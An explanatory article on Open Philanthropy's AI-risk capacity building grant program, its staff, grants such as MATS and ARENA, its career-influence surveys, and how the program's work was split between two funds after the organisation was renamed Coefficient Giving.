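# Open Philanthropy's capacity building program after it became Coefficient Giving

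## What the capacity building program did before the change of name

Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building was a grantmaking program of Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organisation in San Francisco. It paid for courses, fellowships, events, student groups and career changes so that more people would work on dangers such as engineered pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and, according to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, divided the program's work between two funds without changing the team.

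Open Philanthropy chose causes, investigated possible grants and recommended them to its funders. It usually dates its launch to 2014, but in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote that it could be seven, ten or thirteen years old, depending on which founding moment is counted. By 2024 it had about 110 staff and gave away more than $750 million a year. Half of the organisation worked on global health and wellbeing, and the other half worked on global catastrophic risks.

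Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described the first decade as preparation for spending billions of dollars from this one source. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for the foundation (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*). So for a typical grant, its staff investigated and recommended the recipient, and the foundation paid. Open Philanthropy had also begun to run multi-donor funds, in which its grantmakers decide how to spend money pooled from several donors. Early funds dealt with lead poisoning and economic growth.

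A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe, possibly irreversible harm to people worldwide. Open Philanthropy counted only risks that could endanger billions of people, and it concentrated on biosecurity and advanced AI. Its reasoning came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the most cost-effective ways of helping others. If the number of people at stake should determine where money goes, then a neglected threat to billions deserves a lot of funding, even when the threat is uncertain.

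### Capacity building and direct work

Capacity building increases the number, skill and connections of the people and organisations working on a problem. Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as running an experiment on an AI model or drafting a policy. The program aimed to find and support people who might become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*.

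For AI, the team spelled this out in a request for proposals, a public invitation to apply for funding for specified kinds of work. The request concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy offered to fund projects that help new people start working on the risks of such AI, support people already doing that work, or contribute to public discussion of the good and bad effects transformative AI might have. It wanted this capacity in technical research as well as governance, forecasting, information security and economics.

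The call was "not primarily intended to fund direct work in these fields". A university laboratory was unlikely to get general funding for its research, though it might get money for a mentorship program or workshop that it hosted. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the line was fuzzy and expected many grants to fall on both sides of it. For example, research fellows learn by producing research, so the same stipend pays for both the training and the research.

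In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Claire Zabel, who then led the team, argued that good direct work can recruit people as well as any recruitment program. A new idea gives other researchers smaller questions to take up, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who could not have founded it. Because direct work can also build capacity, a dollar total for "capacity building" depends partly on how Open Philanthropy sorted its grants. It asked applicants whose project suited another team's call to apply there instead.

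The usual reason given for funding recruitment is the multiplier argument, which team member Asya Bergal sets out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). If someone gives up a little direct work to persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it, the two of them will do nearly twice as much over their lifetimes as one would have alone. The argument assumes that the direct work given up was not exceptionally valuable and that deliberate efforts do change careers. The team ran the surveys described below largely to test the second assumption.

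### From community growth to capacity building

The program began as support for the effective altruism community and was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time. Nick Beckstead ran the program part-time until Zabel took over in early 2019. Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined in 2020 and Bergal in 2021. Giving grew much faster than the staff. Zabel reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million in the first months of 2022, though a few unusually large grants raised the 2022 figure.

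By October 2023 the team had its new name. In a public question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2023), staff said that people don't need to be longtermists to work on AI or biological risks, and that the old name implied they did. They also said the team's work had not changed sharply. Open Philanthropy had already called this half of its work "global catastrophic risks" in 2015.

Zabel stepped down in 2024 after more than five years, and Open Philanthropy made Rose interim lead while it searched for a permanent one. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy listed eight people on the program:

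- Eli Rose and Bastian Stern, program officers
- Asya Bergal and Ben Esche, senior program associates
- Kasey Shibayama, Michael Townsend and Qurat Zainab, program associates
- Jennifer Waldmann, program operations coordinator

By September Open Philanthropy had added a ninth, the program associate Matt Putz.

In May 2024 the program reported that it had made more than 1,080 grants since it began, totalling more than $350 million. That is an average of roughly $320,000 a grant, though grants ranged from small sums for individuals to multi-year support for organisations. A year later the totals were more than 1,270 grants and $440 million. The published figures were the same in September 2025, so they probably did not include the most recent grants.

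### How to get money from the program

As of May 2024, Open Philanthropy advertised several ways to apply for funding. Career development and transition funding was for people preparing for or moving into relevant work. The University Organizer Fellowship supported organisers of student groups, and smaller schemes paid for new university courses and for translating web content. Open Philanthropy also invited applications for projects that engaged young people or produced content. Anything that didn't fit these schemes could be submitted through a general application.

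The team later replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two broader ones: the AI call described above, and a call for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism and related topics. The AI call had no deadline and was open to individuals and organisations, for part-time or full-time projects. Open Philanthropy expected to decide most cases within eight weeks and encouraged people who were unsure of their eligibility to apply anyway.

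The program had already funded projects including online courses by BlueDot Impact, bootcamps by ML4Good and a 2023 research workshop run by FAR.AI. It also described hypothetical projects it hoped to see, such as a retreat for law students, a reading group for engineers in New York and a documentary series on whether powerful AI systems might scheme against their developers.

### One grantee: MATS

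MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for a period of research in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Berger chose it as the success story for Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By his account, MATS received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

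Berger apparently means the grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, which matches in size and year. It supported two Stanford professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and planned student research and a speaker series. But the record does not mention MATS, which ran its first program two years later, in the winter of 2021–22. Early grants that name MATS totaled $195,000, and Open Philanthropy classed them under AI risk, outside the capacity building program. The third cohort received $2,047,268 in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*.

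These points don't make the 2019 grant a bad one. Open Philanthropy paid for a speaker series and ended up with a major training program, the kind of luck that early, flexible funding is supposed to make more likely. But Berger chose this example in hindsight from more than a thousand grants, and one success is little evidence of how the others turned out. He also discloses in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

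The alumni figure is also uncertain, because it depends on who responded. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent independently. Only 72 people responded, 46 per cent of alumni of the first four programs. The share among all those alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked in the field, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did.

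Even a perfect count of placements would not show what MATS changed, because a program that admits one applicant in twenty selects people who might well have found such work anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She described MATS as one of the more transparent programs and cited its own finding that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She added that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have hired somebody equally good, which placement figures do not measure.

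Her remedy would take little extra work because programs already score their applicants. They could follow those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed, and compare their careers eighteen months later. Because cohorts are small, several programs would have to pool their data. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good raised a more fundamental objection, that a program exists mostly for its three best participants, who have no counterpart among the near misses. When a different commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to reach an AI safety job without the program, but neither side has the data to settle the question.

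Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, objected that its main purpose is to get people into the field faster, and that whether they would have been hired without it is secondary. There is some evidence of acceleration, again self-reported: 10 per cent of alumni said MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Kidd also points to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it would not exist without MATS. If a few such cases account for most of MATS's value, the share of alumni in safety jobs is the wrong thing to measure.

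### The team's surveys

The team has twice surveyed people in the field about what brought them there. The first survey ran from September to November 2020, and Rose published part of the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*. It was open only to people the team and its advisers invited, mostly those whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. At most 217 people answered any one question.

The answers showed influence spread more evenly than Rose and Zabel had thought it might be. They had considered it plausible that a handful of projects would prove more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. Of the influence that respondents credited to 34 listed items, 60 to 70 per cent went to organisations, 20 to 30 per cent to books and other content, and 10 to 20 per cent to groups and discussion platforms. On one question that also let respondents credit individual people, about 30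 per cent went to conversations and personal advice. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the influence credited to all groups.

Rose acknowledged the main weakness, calling the results "primarily data about success stories". The data left out people whom the community had put off entirely. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, and the public version omitted some rankings and analysis.

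These results and unpublished analysis helped change how the team worked. Zabel concluded that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, so her team spent less time evaluating grants and more time creating things to fund, such as scholarships and open calls. In the most hands-on version of this, which funders call active grantmaking, the funder identifies a project that should exist, finds someone to lead it and pays for it, instead of waiting for applications. Zabel also noted that more money had become available and that the team learned little from evaluating a familiar grantee for the fifth time. Still, a survey of success stories is weak grounds for evaluating less. Zabel worried less about evaluating too little than about a growing team chasing impressive numbers, and she regretted having asked grantees for too much information for too long.

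The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their career. Bergal reports that 60 per cent named at least one program or organisation the team was funding. University groups were named most often, with 25 per cent, followed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent and the effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent. Six people named MATS, which was then barely two years old.

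Sixty per cent is a high figure for an unprompted question, and it counts against the view that careers are too haphazard for a funder to affect. But it is probably too high, because the team found some respondents through organisations it funds, and people answering a funder's survey have that funder in mind. Bergal mentions both problems and says the team tries to correct for them. The influence of a program also differs from the influence of a grant, because some of these programs might have found other money.

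Harm is even harder to detect in such data. Bergal accepts that this kind of work can misrepresent ideas to the public, alienate potential allies or give power to people who go on to do damage. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency founder from the effective altruism movement who was convicted of fraud. She says her personal best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms.

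Coefficient Giving may have better evidence. In the discussion under the audit, Kidd wrote that it had done several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact. Coefficient Giving has not published any of them.

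## One team, two funds: structure, names and leadership

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program in October 2025 and itself five weeks later. With the second change, capacity building stopped being a separate program area, and its grants now fall under two funds. The people who investigate those grants still work as one team, with the same name and leader.

### Two changes of name

On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its program on Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had concluded from the program's focus on risk that Open Philanthropy opposed AI development, or even technological progress in general. Open Philanthropy wanted to correct that impression and to have a name that would cover work on the benefits of transformative AI, although it called this a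 "nascent area of research". A footnote added two smaller reasons, that the new name was shorter and that it described what the program was for instead of what it was against.

Open Philanthropy still thought most of the best grants would go to preventing catastrophes, because markets neglect public goods, competition tempts developers to underinvest in safety, and governments had reacted slowly. It listed three kinds of work the AI program would keep supporting: technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building. So a month before the reorganisation, Open Philanthropy already described talent work as part of its AI program, even though it still had a separate capacity building program.

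The organisation's own name took longer to change. In February 2025 its leaders discussed whether to keep the name and just rebuild the website, and they decided to have an agency look for other names. Coefficient Giving explains that in 2014 "open" stood for openness to many causes and for an unusual degree of transparency. Staff at the time published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but this became hard to keep up as the organisation grew. Many outsiders also thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, which no longer suited an organisation working with other donors.

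The old name also confused people. Aaron Gertler announced the change on 18 November in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He mentions journalists who thought they were meeting part of OpenAI and applicants who thought they were dealing with the Open Society Foundations. The new name refers to the coefficient in algebra, a number that multiplies whatever stands next to it. "Co" is also meant to suggest collaboration, and "efficient" a concern with cost-effectiveness.

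On the same day, Coefficient Giving turned its program areas, which had been internal divisions, into funds. Each fund has its own public page, and outside donors can support it directly. Each fund also displays its own selection of grants, whereas Open Philanthropy had kept one central database. The move away from a central database makes it harder to follow the capacity building team's work across the two periods.

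### The official account of the split

Gertler explained that Coefficient Giving had divided the capacity building work between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, "but the team's members and structure haven't changed". He added that the team's work had not changed either, because the old program had always combined AI-focused projects with projects that cut across several risks, including effective altruism community work.

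This makes sense once a team and a fund are kept apart. A team investigates and recommends grants, while a fund is a heading under which Coefficient Giving gathers donors and grants with a common purpose. One team can recommend grants for two funds, and several teams can recommend grants for the same fund. Both things happen here, as the arrangement in 2025 and 2026 shows:

| Team | Lead | Fund or funds |
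|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Eli Rose | Navigating Transformative AI; Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities |
| Technical AI Safety | Peter Favaloro | Navigating Transformative AI |
| AI Governance and Policy | Luke Muehlhauser | Navigating Transformative AI |
| Short Timelines Special Projects | Claire Zabel | Navigating Transformative AI |
| Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness |

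Two Coefficient Giving job advertisements provide a check on the official account. *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, which closed on 23 November 2025, listed capacity building as a separate area of catastrophic risk work, alongside Navigating Transformative AI, biosecurity and forecasting. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which closed on 24 May 2026, listed only Navigating Transformative AI and biosecurity at the top level. It included capacity building in the AI entry, with technical research, governance and short-timelines projects, and no longer listed forecasting.

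The capacity building team seems to have stayed separate from the AI program, although these two lists alone suggest that the program absorbed it over the winter. In the spring advertisement, Coefficient Giving recruited for capacity building as a separate team and described the team's subject as AI together with "the broader ecosystem concerned with global catastrophic risks". It sought people with experience in AI safety, biosecurity or related communities. When it announced the same hiring round on the Forum, it again counted capacity building as one of five teams.

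The autumn list probably followed the old program areas, and the spring list followed the funds. Coefficient Giving gave its spring estimate of total spending "across these funds", and autumn applicants still had to write to an Open Philanthropy email address. If this is right, the advertisements support Gertler. But the spring list still gives a misleading description of the team, because it leaves out the Opportunities Fund and makes all capacity building look like AI work.

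The team has hired new members since then. According to their Coefficient Giving profiles, Abbey Chaver joined in September 2025, Liam Alexander in November 2025 and Noah Topper in January 2026. All three have "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" in their job titles. One person's work can fall mainly under one of the two funds. Qurat Zainab, who was on the team before the change of name, mostly evaluates grants for building the field of AI safety, according to Zainab's profile. Coefficient Giving also noted in the spring advertisement that the team often helps other teams with their grantmaking, so not all of its time goes to its own two funds.

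### Published totals that do not match

The grant totals are harder to reconcile than the job advertisements. Archived copies of Open Philanthropy's page for the old program from mid-2025 give different totals, the highest being more than 1,310 grants and $500 million. Coefficient Giving's later page for the new fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, gives more than 250 grants and $400 million.

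The number of grants fell by about four-fifths from the highest count in 2025, while the money fell by only a fifth. The average grant rose from roughly $380,000 to $1.6 million. The number of grants also fell from the spring 2024 total of 1,080, but the money rose from that spring's total of $350 million. A running total of past grants cannot shrink, so the two pages must count different sets of grants. Coefficient Giving does not explain the difference.

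The Opportunities Fund also pays for academic research on catastrophic risks, and the capacity building team's AI grants belong to the other fund. The new total is therefore not the team's lifetime giving, and the difference between the two totals is not the AI-focused share of the old program.

Outside analysts have to work around this. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety from the public grants of both funds. It leaves out unpublished grants because their total is unknown. The estimate covers the AI work of several teams, so it cannot be used as a budget for the capacity building team.

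### How individual grants fall under the two funds

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a machine learning engineering course for people who want technical jobs in AI alignment. Open Philanthropy recommended £817,200 (then about $1 million) for the course, according to its grant record, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. The funder raised the grant, dated January 2025, to £845,790 (about $1,037,061) that May, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, part of a reference site that reproduces Coefficient Giving's grant records. ARENA had received about $318,000 in July 2024, also according to Longterm Wiki, so its funding more than tripled from one grant to the next.

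Open Philanthropy labelled both grants "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", the name of the old program. ARENA works only on AI, so by Gertler's description a similar grant today would belong to the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. This is an inference from the course's subject, as neither fund appears in the record of the 2025 grant.

The Global Challenges Project runs workshops that introduce students to dangers from AI and biotechnology. It received about $688,000 in March 2023. Because the workshops cover more than one risk, a new grant for them would presumably come under the Opportunities Fund. If the organisers taught only AI safety, the grant would fit better under the other fund, though the same team could investigate it and the same foundation could pay for it.

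There is slightly more evidence for effective altruism grants. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy gave a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and supports its groups, to cover the cost of separating from EVF USA, a charity that had housed it. By March 2026, the grant's old web address redirected to the Opportunities Fund's page, as a copy stored in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* shows. The redirect is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving classifies the grant internally, but it fits what Gertler wrote.

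The new funds also remove an inconsistency. Open Philanthropy had classed early grants to MATS under AI risk and these grants to ARENA under capacity building, although both programs train people for technical work on AI safety. Both now belong under AI. This is simpler for donors who want to support AI safety training, but it makes the capacity building team harder to judge, because the fund's name no longer shows which team recommended a grant.

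### Who leads the team

Eli Rose led capacity building before and after the reorganisation. Open Philanthropy listed him as a program officer in May 2025, and while he still had that title he described himself on the Forum as the team's leader. By March 2026 he was program director, but his job had not visibly changed. He leads the team and oversees its grantmaking, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. He is also the only staff member named on the Opportunities Fund's page. Before joining, he was director of engineering at an educational technology company.

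George Rosenfeld, deputy director for global catastrophic risks, oversees Rose's team. He also oversees the technical AI safety team, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. He joined in March 2024, after working as chief of staff at Effective Ventures UK and as a consultant at McKinsey. Emily Oehlsen, the president, ranks above him and leads all AI and biosecurity work. She joined in 2021 and, according to her Coefficient Giving profile, previously led the organisation's work on global health and wellbeing and on farm animal welfare. She and Rosenfeld were already running the division when Coefficient Giving advertised for staff in November 2025.

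These reporting lines do not match the division into funds. Rosenfeld oversees two of the four teams in the AI fund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, as managing director of public policy, responsible for both U.S. AI policy work and the Abundance and Growth Fund. In its 2026 updates, Coefficient Giving announced several other senior appointments but no new head of capacity building.

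Several changes that look like results of the new name are older than it:

- The team had dropped "effective altruism" from its own name by October 2023.
- Rose took over from Claire Zabel in 2024, at first as interim lead.
- By January 2025 the team had decided to stop paying stipends to undergraduate organisers, while continuing them for graduate organisers of groups outside effective altruism. Rose's reasons were that it is less unusual to pay graduate students for their time and that they generally give up more to do the work.
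- The AI program had its new name in October 2025, before the organisation had one.

### The Short Timelines team

Claire Zabel stayed at the organisation after she left capacity building. According to her Coefficient Giving profile, she ran the team from 2018 to 2024, though she herself dates the start to early 2019. She also oversaw biosecurity in 2018–2019 and again in 2023–2024. She is now managing director of Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon.

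In November 2025 Coefficient Giving called this a new team and advertised for a chief of staff. The team was therefore in place within days of the organisation's name change, so planning for it must have begun earlier. The chief of staff's possible tasks included sending a project proposal to 15 experts on AI strategy and rewriting it based on their answers, or helping Zabel choose between two large projects for the next quarter. Moritz von Knebel, formerly chief of staff at the Institute for Law and AI, took the role in May 2026, according to his Coefficient Giving profile.

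Zabel's team overlaps with her old one. It recruits founders, helps new organisations start and looks for people to fill important jobs, which are all capacity building in the ordinary sense. It can also do research, invest or work with for-profit companies, and Coefficient Giving describes it as less focused on grantmaking than the other teams. Rose's team concentrates on lasting infrastructure and ways for new people to enter the field.

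The case for having both depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. A student group may take years to produce an experienced researcher, which is little help if the technology arrives first. Finding a capable founder for an urgent project could help much sooner. Coefficient Giving did not present this question as settled in November 2025. One sample task for a different post was to write a memo on how far the division was betting on short timelines in its grantmaking, and how it could shift in either direction.

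### Distance from effective altruism

Gertler wrote in the announcement that Coefficient Giving was not stepping back from effective altruism, though the new name and the separate fund for that work could suggest it was. He raised the question himself and answered "Nope". He wrote that Coefficient Giving still saw effective altruism as a community of people who shared many of its goals, and that it would keep funding organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism that help the community grow. He added that it had no plans to narrow its giving.

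His readers barely discussed the question, and none argued that Coefficient Giving was distancing itself from effective altruism. Most of the comments were about the name itself. Nick Laing liked the reasoning behind it but found the result "a bit nerdy and clunky", and Agnes Stenlund was wary of any name that needs so much explaining. Others replied that a funder looking for very rich donors has little need for broad appeal, or that people would stop noticing the name once they knew what the organisation did. Commenters also discussed abbreviations at length.

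The worry still has some basis, though more because of the funds than the name. Donors who can choose a fund can pay for AI safety training without also paying for effective altruism groups. Gertler conceded that donors' choices might shift the balance between funds away from what Coefficient Giving would consider ideal, and said the organisation was comfortable with that. Effective altruism's share could therefore shrink without anyone at Coefficient Giving deciding that it should, though no published figure shows that this has happened.

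The program's public wording has become more explicit about effective altruism. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's page for the program described its purpose as building a community of people who address threats to humanity. "Effective altruism" appeared there only in the team's former name and in the title of a call for proposals. On the Opportunities Fund's page, Coefficient Giving now lists projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement" among the things it wants to fund. This addition makes it unlikely that the organisation is trying to hide the connection.

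Coefficient Giving also funds effective altruism work that was never part of the capacity building program. Its Effective Giving and Careers Fund, which it started as a program in 2022, supports such work with a focus on global health and wellbeing. The fund had made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million when Coefficient Giving announced plans to nearly triple the money available to it in 2026. This is good evidence against a general retreat from the movement. But it is unclear whether effective altruism groups concerned with catastrophic risks are getting more or less than before, because the Opportunities Fund's total combines their grants with academic research and career support.

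## What opening to other donors means for this work

Coefficient Giving now invites other donors to pay into the two funds that cover capacity building. But its advisers on catastrophic risks mostly help donors give directly to other organisations, and it has not published how much outside money goes to capacity building.

Even before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise other donors once it could handle Good Ventures' giving at scale. Berger dates the shift toward other donors to 2024, when Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders need to give away their fortune in their lifetimes.

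### Ways for a donor to take part

The simplest way for donors to work with Coefficient Giving is to pick a cause, pay into its multi-donor fund and let the organization choose the grants. A donor who wants more control can ask for a custom portfolio, which is a list of possible grants matched to that donor's interests, and decide on each one. Others take advice and then give on their own. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, the organization's help ranges from teaching sessions on an unfamiliar field to vetting grantees and setting up a legal vehicle for the money.

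These arrangements differ in who decides how the money is spent. The capacity building team can spend what donors pay into its funds. It might also suggest a fellowship program for a donor's custom list, but the donor would decide whether to fund it.

Coefficient Giving invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. The figure is a guide to whom it has time for, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that the advice is free and there is no firm minimum. One option for people with less to give is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds, a separate grantmaker, launched in 2026. It takes donations of any size and supports field-building, among other things. It started with about $1 million, and most of its grants are expected to be under $150,000. Despite the similar name, it has no formal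 connection with Coefficient Giving's fund.

A Partnerships team, launched in 2024, works with outside donors. It had ten members by November 2025. Coefficient Giving later advertised for someone to lead this work. The job posting, *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, describes the goal as eventually directing more than $1 billion a year from donors other than Good Ventures.

### Where the outside money has gone

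Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on the organisation's advice in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health. Twelve partners promised more than $125 million to a pooled fund against lead poisoning, which accounts for a large part of the commitments.

The only separate figure for catastrophic risks is older and much smaller. In a job advertisement from early 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had helped individual philanthropists give more than $20 million to such work over the previous year, without any full-time staff dedicated to this. If that year roughly matches 2024, catastrophic risks received about a fifth of the outside money. The figure covers biosecurity and all kinds of AI work, so capacity building can only have been part of it.

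The number has probably grown since. In October 2025 the organisation was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and by spring 2026 it had more than two dozen partners on catastrophic risks. It hopes to advise on hundreds of millions of dollars a year in this area.

### Whether any of it reaches capacity building

Some of the money from other donors probably goes to capacity building, but the evidence is indirect. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an essay written to attract donors, lists capacity as one of three kinds of work that philanthropy can support. Its examples include MATS, BlueDot Impact's courses, and scholarships for researchers who want to move into AI safety. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to present these programs to donors as successes and never recommend a training program to them. However, Open Philanthropy had already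 supported all the essay's examples, and none of them shows that an outside donor contributed.

There is better evidence that little outside money passes through the team's own funds. The Opportunities Fund's page names no outside donor. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving's advertisement for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* to work with rich donors in the San Francisco Bay Area described the job as "strategic advisory work, not fundraising for Coefficient's own vehicles". The advertisement from early 2025 had contained nearly the same condition. So the policy predates the multi-donor funds and continued after they were created.

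The organisation's main reason for advising AI donors instead of pooling their money comes from policy work, where a conservative think tank benefits from recognisably conservative funders and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. This reason is much weaker for capacity building. A machine learning course doesn't lose credibility because its funder also pays for something else, and few donors want to assess hundreds of small career grants one at a time. Pooling would suit this work better than most, so it is a little surprising that the advisers don't push it. Donors can still ask to join either fund, which the advertisement doesn't rule out.

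### The case for more AI safety donors

Coefficient Giving argues in an essay that new donors can do unusually well in AI safety, partly because Good Ventures turns down some excellent grants. If the largest funder rejects grants for reasons other than quality, the best of them remain available to other donors. This is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't assume that new donors have better judgment than Good Ventures.

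The essay then argues that many organisations need several funders. Some of the best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from elsewhere can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

A match is worth less than it seems, though, because Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a grantee does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the least promising grant it still makes. The two dollars together then do as much good as four marginal dollars. Good Ventures' dollar would have done one marginal dollar's worth of good elsewhere, so the outside donor's dollar has done as much good as the other three. If the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant, the outside donor's dollar does as much good as one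 marginal dollar, and the match adds nothing.

Another premise is that Open Philanthropy makes mistakes that independent funders can correct. It admits it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from other donors, was already paying for some of that research.

Finally, the essay argues that the field has too little money. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety. The comparison makes it less likely that AI safety has run out of things to fund, though it can't show how much the field ought to get.

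Coefficient Giving concludes from these premises that it can typically offer outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It doesn't publish the calculation. The general shortage of money can't explain the ratio, because a shortage makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more cost-effective too. Most of the advantage has to come from what Good Ventures won't fund and from grantees that need a second funder. The estimate covers AI safety as a whole, with no separate multiple for training or community projects. I expect a lower one for ordinary training programs, which Good Ventures already funds and which gain less from having politically varied donors.

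### What Good Ventures will not fund

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of smaller causes. They made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It was not leaving any whole program, but it no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term.

One reader of the Forum's copy of *An update from Good Ventures* couldn't find a list of these causes, so another named the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally in their own right). None of these is itself community or talent work, but training people in a subject is harder when it loses a funder. Digital minds is the subject closest to the capacity building team's field.

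A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding* estimated that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had also lost significant money for work on digital sentience, but called the estimate speculative. Other donors replaced some of that money but made no long-term commitments. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised to support the organisation's insect welfare work through 2026.

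Oliver Habryka's claim comes closest to addressing community work. He leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarises his belief that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024 and that this constrained Open Philanthropy. A critic's account of someone else's motives is weak evidence about them, but it does show that at least one builder of community infrastructure thought the restrictions went beyond animals and digital minds.

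Another gap is funding for conservative AI policy groups, the only example Coefficient Giving's essay gives of work that may not suit Good Ventures. Preparing conservatives for careers in AI policy would count as capacity building, so this limit could affect talent programs too. The essay doesn't mention any training program that lost funding because of it.

A funder's exclusions do more damage when people don't know about them. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Forum declined to criticise Good Ventures for following its values but argued that such a dominant funder should be open about what it won't support. Someone who cares about an excluded area might do more good by earning money to fund it than by working in it, but they can't choose sensibly without knowing that it's excluded.

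### Many donors, one adviser

New donors who all follow the same adviser add money but little new judgment. The adviser can direct them to good projects that Good Ventures has declined, but not easily to projects that the adviser itself has wrongly dismissed. So the essay's argument about correcting mistakes holds only if some donors disagree with Coefficient Giving or get their information elsewhere.

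Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grantmakers have held roles at more than one funder. Bergal was already chair of EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund when she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021. Max Daniel, who chaired another EA Funds fund, joined in 2022. Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. EA Funds itself described these ties, and wrote that after the FTX Future Fund shut down, both organisations had become more interested in having a grantmaker "legibly independent" of Open Philanthropy.

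Coefficient Giving accepts part of the worry. It recommends the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advise AI safety donors and run funds independently of it, and says it is glad they exist. Longview received early support from Open Philanthropy, so it is not entirely independent, but its staff make their own recommendations. Donors are also free to refuse the recommendations on a custom list.

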